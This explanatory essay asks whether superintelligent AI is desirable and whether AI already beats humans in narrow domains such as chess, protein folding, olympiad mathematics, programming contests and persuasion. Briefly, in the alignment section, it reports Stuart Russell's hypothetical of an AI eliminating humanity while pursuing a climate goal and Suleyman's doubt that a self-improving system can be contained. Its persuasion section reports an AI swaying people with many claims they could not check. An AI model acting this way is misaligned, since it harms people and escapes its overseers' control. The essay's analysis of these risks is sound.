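# Whether AI smarter than humans is desirable, and whether it already exists in narrow domains

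## The question and the two claims inside it

Superintelligence usually means an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Nobody has shown that they have one, but since 2025 several of the largest technology companies have said they mean to build one, and people disagree about whether anyone should. Supporters expect faster science, better medicine and much more wealth. Opponents think people might lose control of such a system, or that human life could go badly with it even if it followed instructions.

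The dispute contains two claims that are easily confused. The desirability question is whether anyone should build AI that is smarter than humans in general. Measurement alone cannot settle it, because the answer also depends on how much risk is acceptable, who would bear it and what a good future would contain. The existence claim is that AI smarter than humans already exists in some domains. People can test this by giving a machine and a group of humans the same task and comparing the results.

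Suppose a woman says that nobody should build machines smarter than us. Her brother replies that it is a bit late for that, since AI already diagnoses better than doctors, and asks what the worry is. She was talking about what people should do, and she meant a machine that outdoes people at nearly everything. He replied with a fact about a system that does one part of a doctor's job. For that fact to answer her, he needs at least two further premises, that the diagnostic system resembles the machine she fears in the ways that make her afraid, and that the system has turned out well. He may be right about both, but he hasn't stated either, and people rarely notice the gap in ordinary conversation.

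People also make this mistake in the other direction. Someone who dreads superintelligence may feel obliged to deny that a chess program is "really" better than a grandmaster at anything, but admitting it would not lose them the larger argument. A person can consistently believe that machines diagnose illness better than doctors and that nobody should build superintelligence, or that no machine has yet matched a good doctor and that AI companies should move faster.

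### The basic terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from data and only a little from rules that a programmer wrote. Nearly all the models in the present dispute are neural networks, which consist of a very large number of simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts these weights. The network produces an output for an example, and an automatic procedure measures how far the output is from the target and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times.

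The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, traces the approach back to a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb and to the Perceptron of 1957, a network on a room-sized IBM computer that learned to recognise simple visual patterns. He calls such networks black boxes because people can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow what happens in between. Researchers have since worked out some, but far from all, of what happens inside. Engineers choose the data and the target, but they have to test the network to discover what skill results.

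A large language model is a neural network trained on text, first to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and then to follow instructions and work through problems. The chat assistants ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (from Anthropic) and Gemini (from Google) run on such models. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* points out that their training text is far more than any human could read in a lifetime.

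These are general models, trained for many tasks at once. A narrow system does one task or a small set of them. For example, AlphaGo Zero, which the AI laboratory DeepMind made in 2017, can only play the board game Go. It learned by playing against itself millions of times, without records of human games, and within days could defeat earlier versions of AlphaGo, which had already beaten the world's best players. Generality refers to the range of tasks a system can do, not how well it does them, so a general model can be better than people at one task and worse at another.

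Companies often speak of an intermediate goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition. According to Time magazine, OpenAI has usually meant a system that works largely on its own and does most paid work better than people can. Others define it as a system that matches humans on all tasks. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI under either definition.

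A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with each other or with human test-takers. One example is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model scored 98% and described the benchmark as saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the test to distinguish strong models from stronger ones. Benchmarks supply a lot of the evidence for the existence claim, but developers can game them, and a high score may not carry over to real work, as The Business Times noted in its report on one company's results, *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026).

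An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. OpenAI's examples for GPT-6 Astra include filling in online forms, updating customer records and installing software. The underlying model may be the same one that answers questions in a chat window. A person can ignore a wrong answer in a chat, but when an agent takes a wrong step, it has already acted before the person can step in.

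Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives social media feeds as an everyday example of failure. He says their algorithms are extremely good at keeping people scrolling, which serves a short-term preference and overrides what the same people want in the long run. The stakes rise with more capable systems. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Time in 2024 that a system given a reasonable-looking goal, such as fixing climate change, could eliminate humanity to achieve it. This could happen without any malice if the system's instructions left out most of what people care about.

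### From Good's last invention to a corporate goal

The idea of building such a machine is about sixty years old. Its classic statement is Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good was a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. He became interested in neural networks after IBM asked him in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron.

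Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. People would then no longer need to invent anything themselves, so he called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

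Barrat complains that writers who repeat that phrase usually leave out the condition that follows it, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yet Good opened the paper by declaring that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". On Barrat's reading, Good thought that human thinking could not keep up with war, the nuclear arms race and pollution, and that only better thinking could save the species. His longtime assistant, Leslie Pendleton, later told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

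Good therefore took a side on desirability, at least in 1965, but did not claim that such a machine existed, since he had none to point to. His reasoning also depends heavily on one skill, the ability to design machines. Without it, a machine that surpassed everyone at chess, medicine and poetry would not set off an intelligence explosion, though a machine that was brilliant at AI research might, even if it was bad at poetry. Scientific American applies much the same reasoning to current models, arguing that what matters is whether a system can reliably redesign and upgrade itself, not what people call it.

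In 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. For years OpenAI described its mission as building AGI, but in January 2025 Altman wrote that the company was beginning to turn its aim past AGI "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Time quotes this passage from his blog post "Reflections", which Inquirer's *Sam Altman reaffirms OpenAI's work towards superintelligence* (2025) also covered. By June he was calling OpenAI, "before anything else", a "superintelligence research company".

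On July 30, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that "developing superintelligence is now in sight" and promised to bring a personal one to everyone, to help them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with a plan he attributed to others in the industry, in which a central superintelligence would automate all valuable work and humanity would live on a dole from its output.

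On November 6, Mustafa Suleyman (2025) announced in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that he would lead a new superintelligence team at Microsoft AI. He expressed much more unease than the other two. He wrote that nobody he had met, in any laboratory or policy office, had a reassuring answer to how people would contain (secure and control) a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are, let alone align it. He proposed building systems that each stay mostly within one domain and have limited autonomy. His leading example is a "medical superintelligence", which he supports with his company's own diagnosis study. Used this way, the word can describe a system that surpasses doctors at medicine and does little else, rather than an intellect far ahead of people in practically every field. A reader who sees both uses in one week could easily assume that the companies are all describing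 the same project.

Good's mechanism also appears in these documents. Meta's letter reports "glimpses" of AI systems improving themselves, though slowly so far, and Altman describes using AI in AI research as a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, the loop in which each system helps to make a better successor. Opposition has grown over the same period, with a public Statement on Superintelligence in 2025 and calls to slow down in 2026, some of them from the heads of AI companies. Altman was still enthusiastic in July 2026, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as expecting superintelligence to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world".

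### Frontier systems at the end of 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI again released new frontier models, the field's term for the most capable general models, in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on November 10 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as OpenAI's model for the hardest projects. Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Its results are uneven, however. Anthropic's own figures, reproduced by TecAdmin, give it 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, but only 51.4% on AutomationBench, where Gemini 4 Carbon is slightly ahead. The most striking results are in particular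 domains. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's results with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. According to the company, its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. The model also helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them new. OpenAI also considers Good's scenario in its routine safety assessments. The system card for GPT-6.2, the safety document that accompanies the model, covers threats from AI self-improvement alongside biological and cyber threats, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

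### The argument from existing systems

Altman places present systems and superintelligence on "one smooth curve", along which each wonder becomes routine before the next arrives, and he includes life-saving diagnoses among the wonders people are already used to. The brother at the dinner table has a similar picture in mind. His argument, with its missing premises filled in, is that AI smarter than humans already exists in some domains, from chess to diagnosis, and that people have lived with it safely and gained from it. AI that is generally smarter than humans would, on this argument, be more of the same, so people have no good reason to fear it or to refrain from building it.

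## What "smarter than humans" can mean

The brother uses the phrase "smarter than humans" twice in his argument, first for machines that people already have and then for a machine that nobody has built. The argument works only if the phrase means roughly the same thing both times. But the phrase doesn't specify which humans the machine beats, at how many tasks, by how much or under what conditions. Depending on those details, it can include a pocket calculator or exclude every existing machine.

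"Smarter than humans" could mean smarter than the median adult, a working expert, the best person alive or all of humanity together. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems, would compare them with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A model could beat 99% of such a sample at medical reasoning and still be worse than every doctor, because fewer than one adult in a hundred is a doctor. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same company, proposed a higher standard that counts only adults with the relevant skill.

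Finding the best person alive is harder still. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that even a very good sample probably misses some of the range of human ability. Chess rankings identify the players an engine has to beat, but nobody ranks the world's best diagnosticians. It therefore helps to distinguish "superhuman" from "expert-level". A superhuman system is better than every human at a stated task under stated conditions. An expert-level system equals or beats the experts who took the same test, which is usually the most a medical study can show.

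The test conditions matter as much as the people a system is compared with. Burnell and colleagues want both sides to have the same instructions, response format and tools. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical memory, they point out, the test measures only its ability to search. Sometimes a fair comparison gives people more help. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the driver it would replace. The people and their test conditions together make up the comparator, and changing it can turn a win for the machine into a loss even if the machine stays the same.

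### Bostrom's definition and Legg and Hutter's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "superintelligence" a standard term with his 2014 book of that name. He defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). This definition requires a large margin over humans across a wide range of tasks, but does not specify which humans. Another passage of the book, reproduced in AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon*, makes the comparison with "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains", which is clearer about the people but looser about the tasks. Bostrom also describes a "strong superintelligence" far beyond the combined intellect of all humanity, a level that a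 machine could reach long after it met the first definition.

He says a superintelligence could surpass people by thinking much faster, by combining a great many smaller intelligences, or by thinking better. These are all comparisons with people, and Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without one. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the informal definition that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expresses each part of it mathematically.

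An agent, in their broad sense, is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is whatever responds to those actions, with a new observation and a reward, which is a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins after a correct guess. With fair coins the best strategy is to guess "one" every time. A more capable agent would keep count of the results in case the coins were biased. Their measure is

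$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is one environment. $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a random string of the same length typically needs a program about as long as the string itself. The term $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity. $\Sigma$ adds up the weighted rewards over every environment in $E$, and the total, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the agent's universal intelligence.

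Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, a sensible person would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure $K$. Legg and Hutter show that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits to $K$, which they expect to be small, but even ten bits would change an environment's weight about a thousandfold.

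Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding $K(\mu)$ requires ruling out every shorter program that might give the same description, and some of those programs may run forever. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s established that no general method can tell which ones will eventually stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can approach the true value but never finish.

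The brother's best example of a machine smarter than humans is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Even without calculating exact scores, Legg and Hutter conclude that under the formula it would score below a crude learning program that just keeps a table of which actions have worked before. Deep Blue does extremely well at chess, but chess carries little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue does badly in nearly every other environment.

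### The Levels of AGI grid

Morris and colleagues rate AI systems on two dimensions instead of a single number. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The examples below are theirs, and the language models among them date from 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) | General (a wide range of non-physical tasks) |
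|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | People working through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; language models at short essays and simple coding | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly; the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
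| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue; AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | The chess engine Stockfish; AlphaFold | Superintelligence (none) |

"Levels of AGI" puts the calculator at Level 0 because it does not count calculators as AI, however good they are at arithmetic. It puts the chess engine Deep Blue at Level 4 and the modern engine Stockfish at Level 5. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, is also at Level 5 because the paper rates it as better than the world's top scientists at this one task. Superintelligence is at Level 5 too, but in the column for general systems rather than narrow ones, so a chess engine does not get closer to it by playing better chess.

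A current general model is harder to place. To reach a level in the right-hand column, a system must meet the standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. "Levels of AGI" placed the language models of September 2023 at Level 1 and gave mathematics as an example of their weakness. That placement applies only to those models, and the mathematics example is out of date.

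Researchers dispute whether general models have since reached Level 2. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that these models have human-level intelligence. They write that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent systems exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, they use three tiers of evidence: the first is adequate conversation, the second includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific work. They think frontier models have reached the first two. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), published four months later, defines AGI as Level 2 in the general column and describes current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough".

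The two sides could agree on every test score and still disagree, because Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass. Running the existing tests would not be enough either, because Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in those for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). Level 2 seems a reasonable guess for a frontier model in late 2026, with some of its skills well above that level and others below it.

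Having only two columns in the grid, narrow and general, may be part of the problem. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) attributes this criticism to Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, whose paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses five degrees of generality instead. This suits present models better, though someone still has to decide which tasks to count.

### Savants and strange intelligence

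In a forthcoming paper, "The Global Brain Argument", which Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss at length, the philosopher Susan Schneider distinguishes superintelligence from "savant" AI, which is far above people at some things and far below them at others. She puts chatbots such as ChatGPT in the savant group. They are much more flexible than a chess program and already surpass people in several ways, yet they have struggled with tasks as basic as counting. Schneider rejects the common view that AI will progress from narrow systems to a human-like mind and then to something beyond it. She warns that people who are waiting for a machine that behaves just like a person, as a sign that superintelligence is coming next, may never see one.

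Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with most of this, but they note that many autistic people dislike the term "savant". They prefer to call AI a "strange intelligence", meaning one with an unfamiliar pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Even within one domain, it may combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make. Their main evidence comes from programs that label images, which can mislabel a picture after researchers alter it too slightly for a person to notice. Experiments from 2019 found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite these experiments against critics who take the mistakes as proof that such programs understand nothing. They also compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone but which nobody treats as proof that humans are stupid.

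A single absurd mistake or brilliant result therefore does not show whether a system has general intelligence. Someone who scores very high on an IQ test is probably good at many other things, because those abilities tend to go together in people. Nobody has shown that they go together in the same way in a language model, so a model's score supports far fewer conclusions than the same score would for a person. Inferring that a system has a doctor's judgement because it diagnoses better than a doctor assumes that its abilities go together as a person's do.

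Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from the brain. This is less convincing. A different architecture is a good reason to expect AI to make different mistakes, but those mistakes could all become rarer than human ones. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, works very differently from a human brain and still beats every grandmaster.

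### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, that intelligence is not a single dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept". Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each is good at different kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people. He thinks AI will likewise be a growing variety of alien minds that are better than humans at some things and worse at others.

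There is probably no single scale for measuring intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there are countless goals and environments, and no non-arbitrary way to weight them. They would say the same of Legg and Hutter's weights. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised abilities, and proposes measuring how quickly a system learns important new tasks instead of how closely it matches people.

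But a system could be smarter than people without a single scale of intelligence if it beat them on every scale that matters. If one student beats another in every subject, the first did better, and no one has to decide how many points of history are worth a point of physics. Burnell and colleagues profile a hypothetical system that exceeds the best person in their sample on all ten of the mental faculties they propose to test, from perception to social cognition. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a mathematical treatment of firms staffed by people or by AI, calls an AI "supercompetent" if it is more competent than every human in every productive domain. Kelly himself compares minds one ability at a time when he says that squirrels exceed humans at remembering locations and that a calculator is "a genius in math".

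His remaining claim is a prediction that "no one entity will do all we do better". He supports it with the engineer's rule that a design cannot be the best at everything at once, and with the observation that after two centuries of industry, no single machine outdoes an average person at every physical task. This is a serious argument, but it predates today's language models, which combine conversation, programming and mathematics in one system. The engineer's rule is also not enough to support the prediction, because it describes trade-offs between machines. A machine could be worse than specialised programs at every task and still be better than people at all of them. Even if people remained better at some tasks, such as arranging flowers, that would do little to reassure someone who fears superintelligence. Which scales count in "every scale that matters" depends on what one is worried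 about, and for Good's intelligence explosion, skill at designing machines might be enough.

### Hard cases

AI Myths points out that if superintelligence simply meant exceeding human intelligence, a basic calculator would have it. So would a dog that finds drugs in luggage. Neither should count, because each does only one thing. Bostrom made the same point with the calculator, bats and chess programs. Saying that smell is not intelligence is a weaker reason to exclude the dog, because Burnell and colleagues count perception among their ten faculties, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that seeing objects in a cluttered room takes very sophisticated processing. The calculator is still superhuman at arithmetic, and it is a mistake to deny this just to avoid conceding something about AI.

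A corporation is harder to classify, because it can do many kinds of task. An aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner, keep its accounts and fight a lawsuit, and no single person could do all of that. It looks far ahead of one person at many tasks, but not of humanity, since it consists of humans. In *Organizing Intelligence*, the average abilities of a human-only firm always fall within the range that individual people span. Hiring more people makes the firm bigger but does not take it outside that range, and only an AI that outdoes the entire range counts as superintelligent. Under Bostrom's collective route, however, a large enough group of ordinary minds could qualify. People who say that humanity already lives with superintelligences called corporations are usually comparing them with a single person without saying so.

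A model can win a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad and still fail a puzzle that most children could solve. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same. A change in phrasing or formatting can be enough to cause the error. The medal shows that the model is expert-level at olympiad problems, even though it fails the puzzle. It is less clear whether the failure rules out general intelligence. Morris and colleagues write that a system falls short of a level if people can typically do some task that it cannot, but also that the pass mark for a benchmark is probably below 100%, because individual people are inconsistent too. A single failed puzzle should probably not count for much, but a general failure at counting or planning would be a real limit. One would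 have to test many puzzles to tell the two apart.

The olympiad model also shows that "narrow" has two senses. A narrow system is designed to do only a few tasks. Narrow superiority means beating people at some tasks but not others, and both narrow systems and general models can have it. AlphaFold is a narrow system with narrow superiority. The olympiad model is a general model, but it has narrow superiority if it beats nearly everyone at mathematics and does worse than most people at other things. The Levels of AGI grid mixes the two senses, since its "Narrow" column includes both language models, for short essays and simple coding, and systems that can do only the task they are listed for. The distinction affects, among other things, whether a policy of building only narrow systems would allow a given machine. If a chat model diagnoses better than doctors, its superiority may be narrow,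 but the same model can also write software and, with the right tools, run it.

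## Tasks on which machines already beat people

AI already beats people at some tasks, but the quality of the evidence depends on the task. In chess, a machine and a person can play each other, so nobody has to judge whose moves were cleverer. In mathematics or persuasion, somebody has to choose the test, the opponents and the scoring rule, and any of these choices can weaken the claim that a machine is superhuman.

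### Chess and the Elo scale

Chess players have Elo ratings, which turn past results into a forecast of future ones. If player A has the rating $R_a$ and player B has the rating $R_b$, A's expected score in a game between them is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. If A's rating is 800 points higher, the exponent is −800/400, or −2, so $E$ is $1/(1 + 10^{-2})$, or about 0.99. Over 100 games A should score about 99 points, for example by winning 98 and drawing two.

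The best chess engine appears to be much stronger than the best human player. Magnus Carlsen led the January 2026 list of FIDE, the international chess federation, with 2840 points, according to Offsideplus.az's *FIDE has announced the first rating list of the new year* (2026). In May, the engine Stockfish 17.1 had 3792 points on the fast-chess list of CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs against each other. A gap of 952 points gives the engine an expected score of about 0.996.

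The third decimal place of the expected score isn't meaningful, because a rating only has meaning relative to the other players in its pool. FIDE rates people on games against people, and CCRL rates programs on games against programs. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, for two variants of chess. But even if the engine's rating were 400 points too high, the formula would still give it an expected score of about 0.96 against Carlsen, so it is accurate to call the engine superhuman.

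Calling a machine "superhuman" doesn't specify how much better than people it is. Manheim points out in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that chess engines became far better than the top grandmasters only about a decade after Deep Blue. A grandmaster who keeps losing to an engine can't necessarily tell whether it is slightly or vastly better. People know the margin because engines also play one another.

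### AlphaFold

"Levels of AGI" puts AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on the same level as Stockfish. AlphaFold has no human opponent because a protein's chain of amino acids could fold in so many ways that nobody can work out its shape by hand. Biologists measure the shape instead, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, which can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold entered CASP, a blind test that uses proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. Most of its predictions came close to the measurements.

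AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. It is also far faster and cheaper than a biologist who measures the shape in a laboratory, but the measurement is the standard for judging whether AlphaFold's prediction was right.

### Mathematics and programming contests

General models have improved very quickly at mathematics. In 2024 Google's system took two to three days to solve four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for people under 20. In 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each announced a perfect score. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that companies received the problems after the contestants sat the exam and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said the rules forbade human help and that the organisers graded the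 solutions.

Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. Because no higher score is possible, the machines' result can show at most a tie with the best young mathematicians in the world, which is expert-level performance.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 is harder to compare with human performance. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, has to know the answers to mark them, so people have been able to solve the problems. Probably no single mathematician could solve the whole set, and in that sense the model may well be ahead of everyone. To confirm this, someone would have to give mathematicians the same problems under the same conditions.

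At the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, the top contestant scored 498.27 out of 600. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports a score of 535.4 for an AI system that worked under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. Ginsburg believes it is the first system to outscore the best human on a set of problems from this olympiad. The system is a language model specialised for programming contests. Part of its strength comes from a procedure that writes, evaluates and refines many different solutions, far faster than a student could in the same five hours or so. On the 2025 problems, this procedure raised a smaller model's score from 291 to 468.

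The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan are a harder test because the opponents are among the best competitive programmers in the world. In the algorithm division, contestants had seven hours to find exact, efficient solutions to five mathematically difficult problems. An OpenAI system solved all five and scored 8,300 points, while the best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) and Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The system had no internet access. It solved two problems that no human finalist solved, one of which took it about three hours.

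OpenAI also won the heuristic division, in which contestants try to get the highest possible score on an open-ended task. The organisers had deliberately chosen a problem they thought would suit people. Przemysław Dębiak, who had narrowly beaten an OpenAI model in that division a year earlier, told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days to match the machine's score, though he stressed that this was a guess.

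This result is the best evidence so far that a general model can be superhuman at something. An OpenAI researcher described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which the company was about to release, with a little extra software that lets it use more computing power. The evidence comes from one event, which OpenAI sponsored, but the margin was very large and the opponents were the right ones for the comparison. The result doesn't show that the system is better than every programmer at programming in general, because a contest problem comes with a complete statement of what the program must do and an automatic check of the answer, and most work in a software company has neither.

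### Persuasion

Persuasion has no world ranking, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited several kinds of human opponent for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the researchers measured how much further each persuader moved people's ratings than the control chat did.

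| Human persuaders | Points moved, compared with the control chat | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters were highly skilled and well prepared. All of them had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them used a coaching tool for two four-hour sessions to practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily have been due to chance.

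When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, it lost its lead and only tied with the coached debaters. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. The limits also reduced the AI's checkable factual claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

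The AI won by saying more, which may or may not make it smarter. Bostrom would count its speed as a form of intelligence, but these results give little support to the idea of a machine with an uncanny understanding of what moves people. The practical advantage is still real, because nobody who wants to persuade voters by text message has any reason to slow the machine down.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a control chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

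These effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text conversations between strangers, and they accept that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they recruited. "Expert-level" is the safe description of the AI's persuasive ability, though no individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. *Superhuman isn't well specified* argues that many abilities people care about resemble persuasion more than chess, because they are hard to measure and whether AI beats people at them depends on the setting.

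### Where the same models fail

AI has largely overcome its well-known failure on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, game-like environments in which the player has to work out what to do without instructions. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation in September, reports two scores for that model. It scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair one for comparing models. It is less obvious which score to use for a comparison with people, because they also bring their own ways of remembering things to the test.

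Unreliability has been more persistent. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It then uses a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths to estimate the length at which the model succeeds half the time, called its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 this was about 4 hours and 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. Newer models have much longer horizons, but the critic Gary Marcus notes that their 80% horizons are still far shorter than their 50% horizons. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he calls 50% a low bar and stresses that the tasks all come from software development. He is right about both, although a model succeeds more often on tasks shorter than its 50% horizon.

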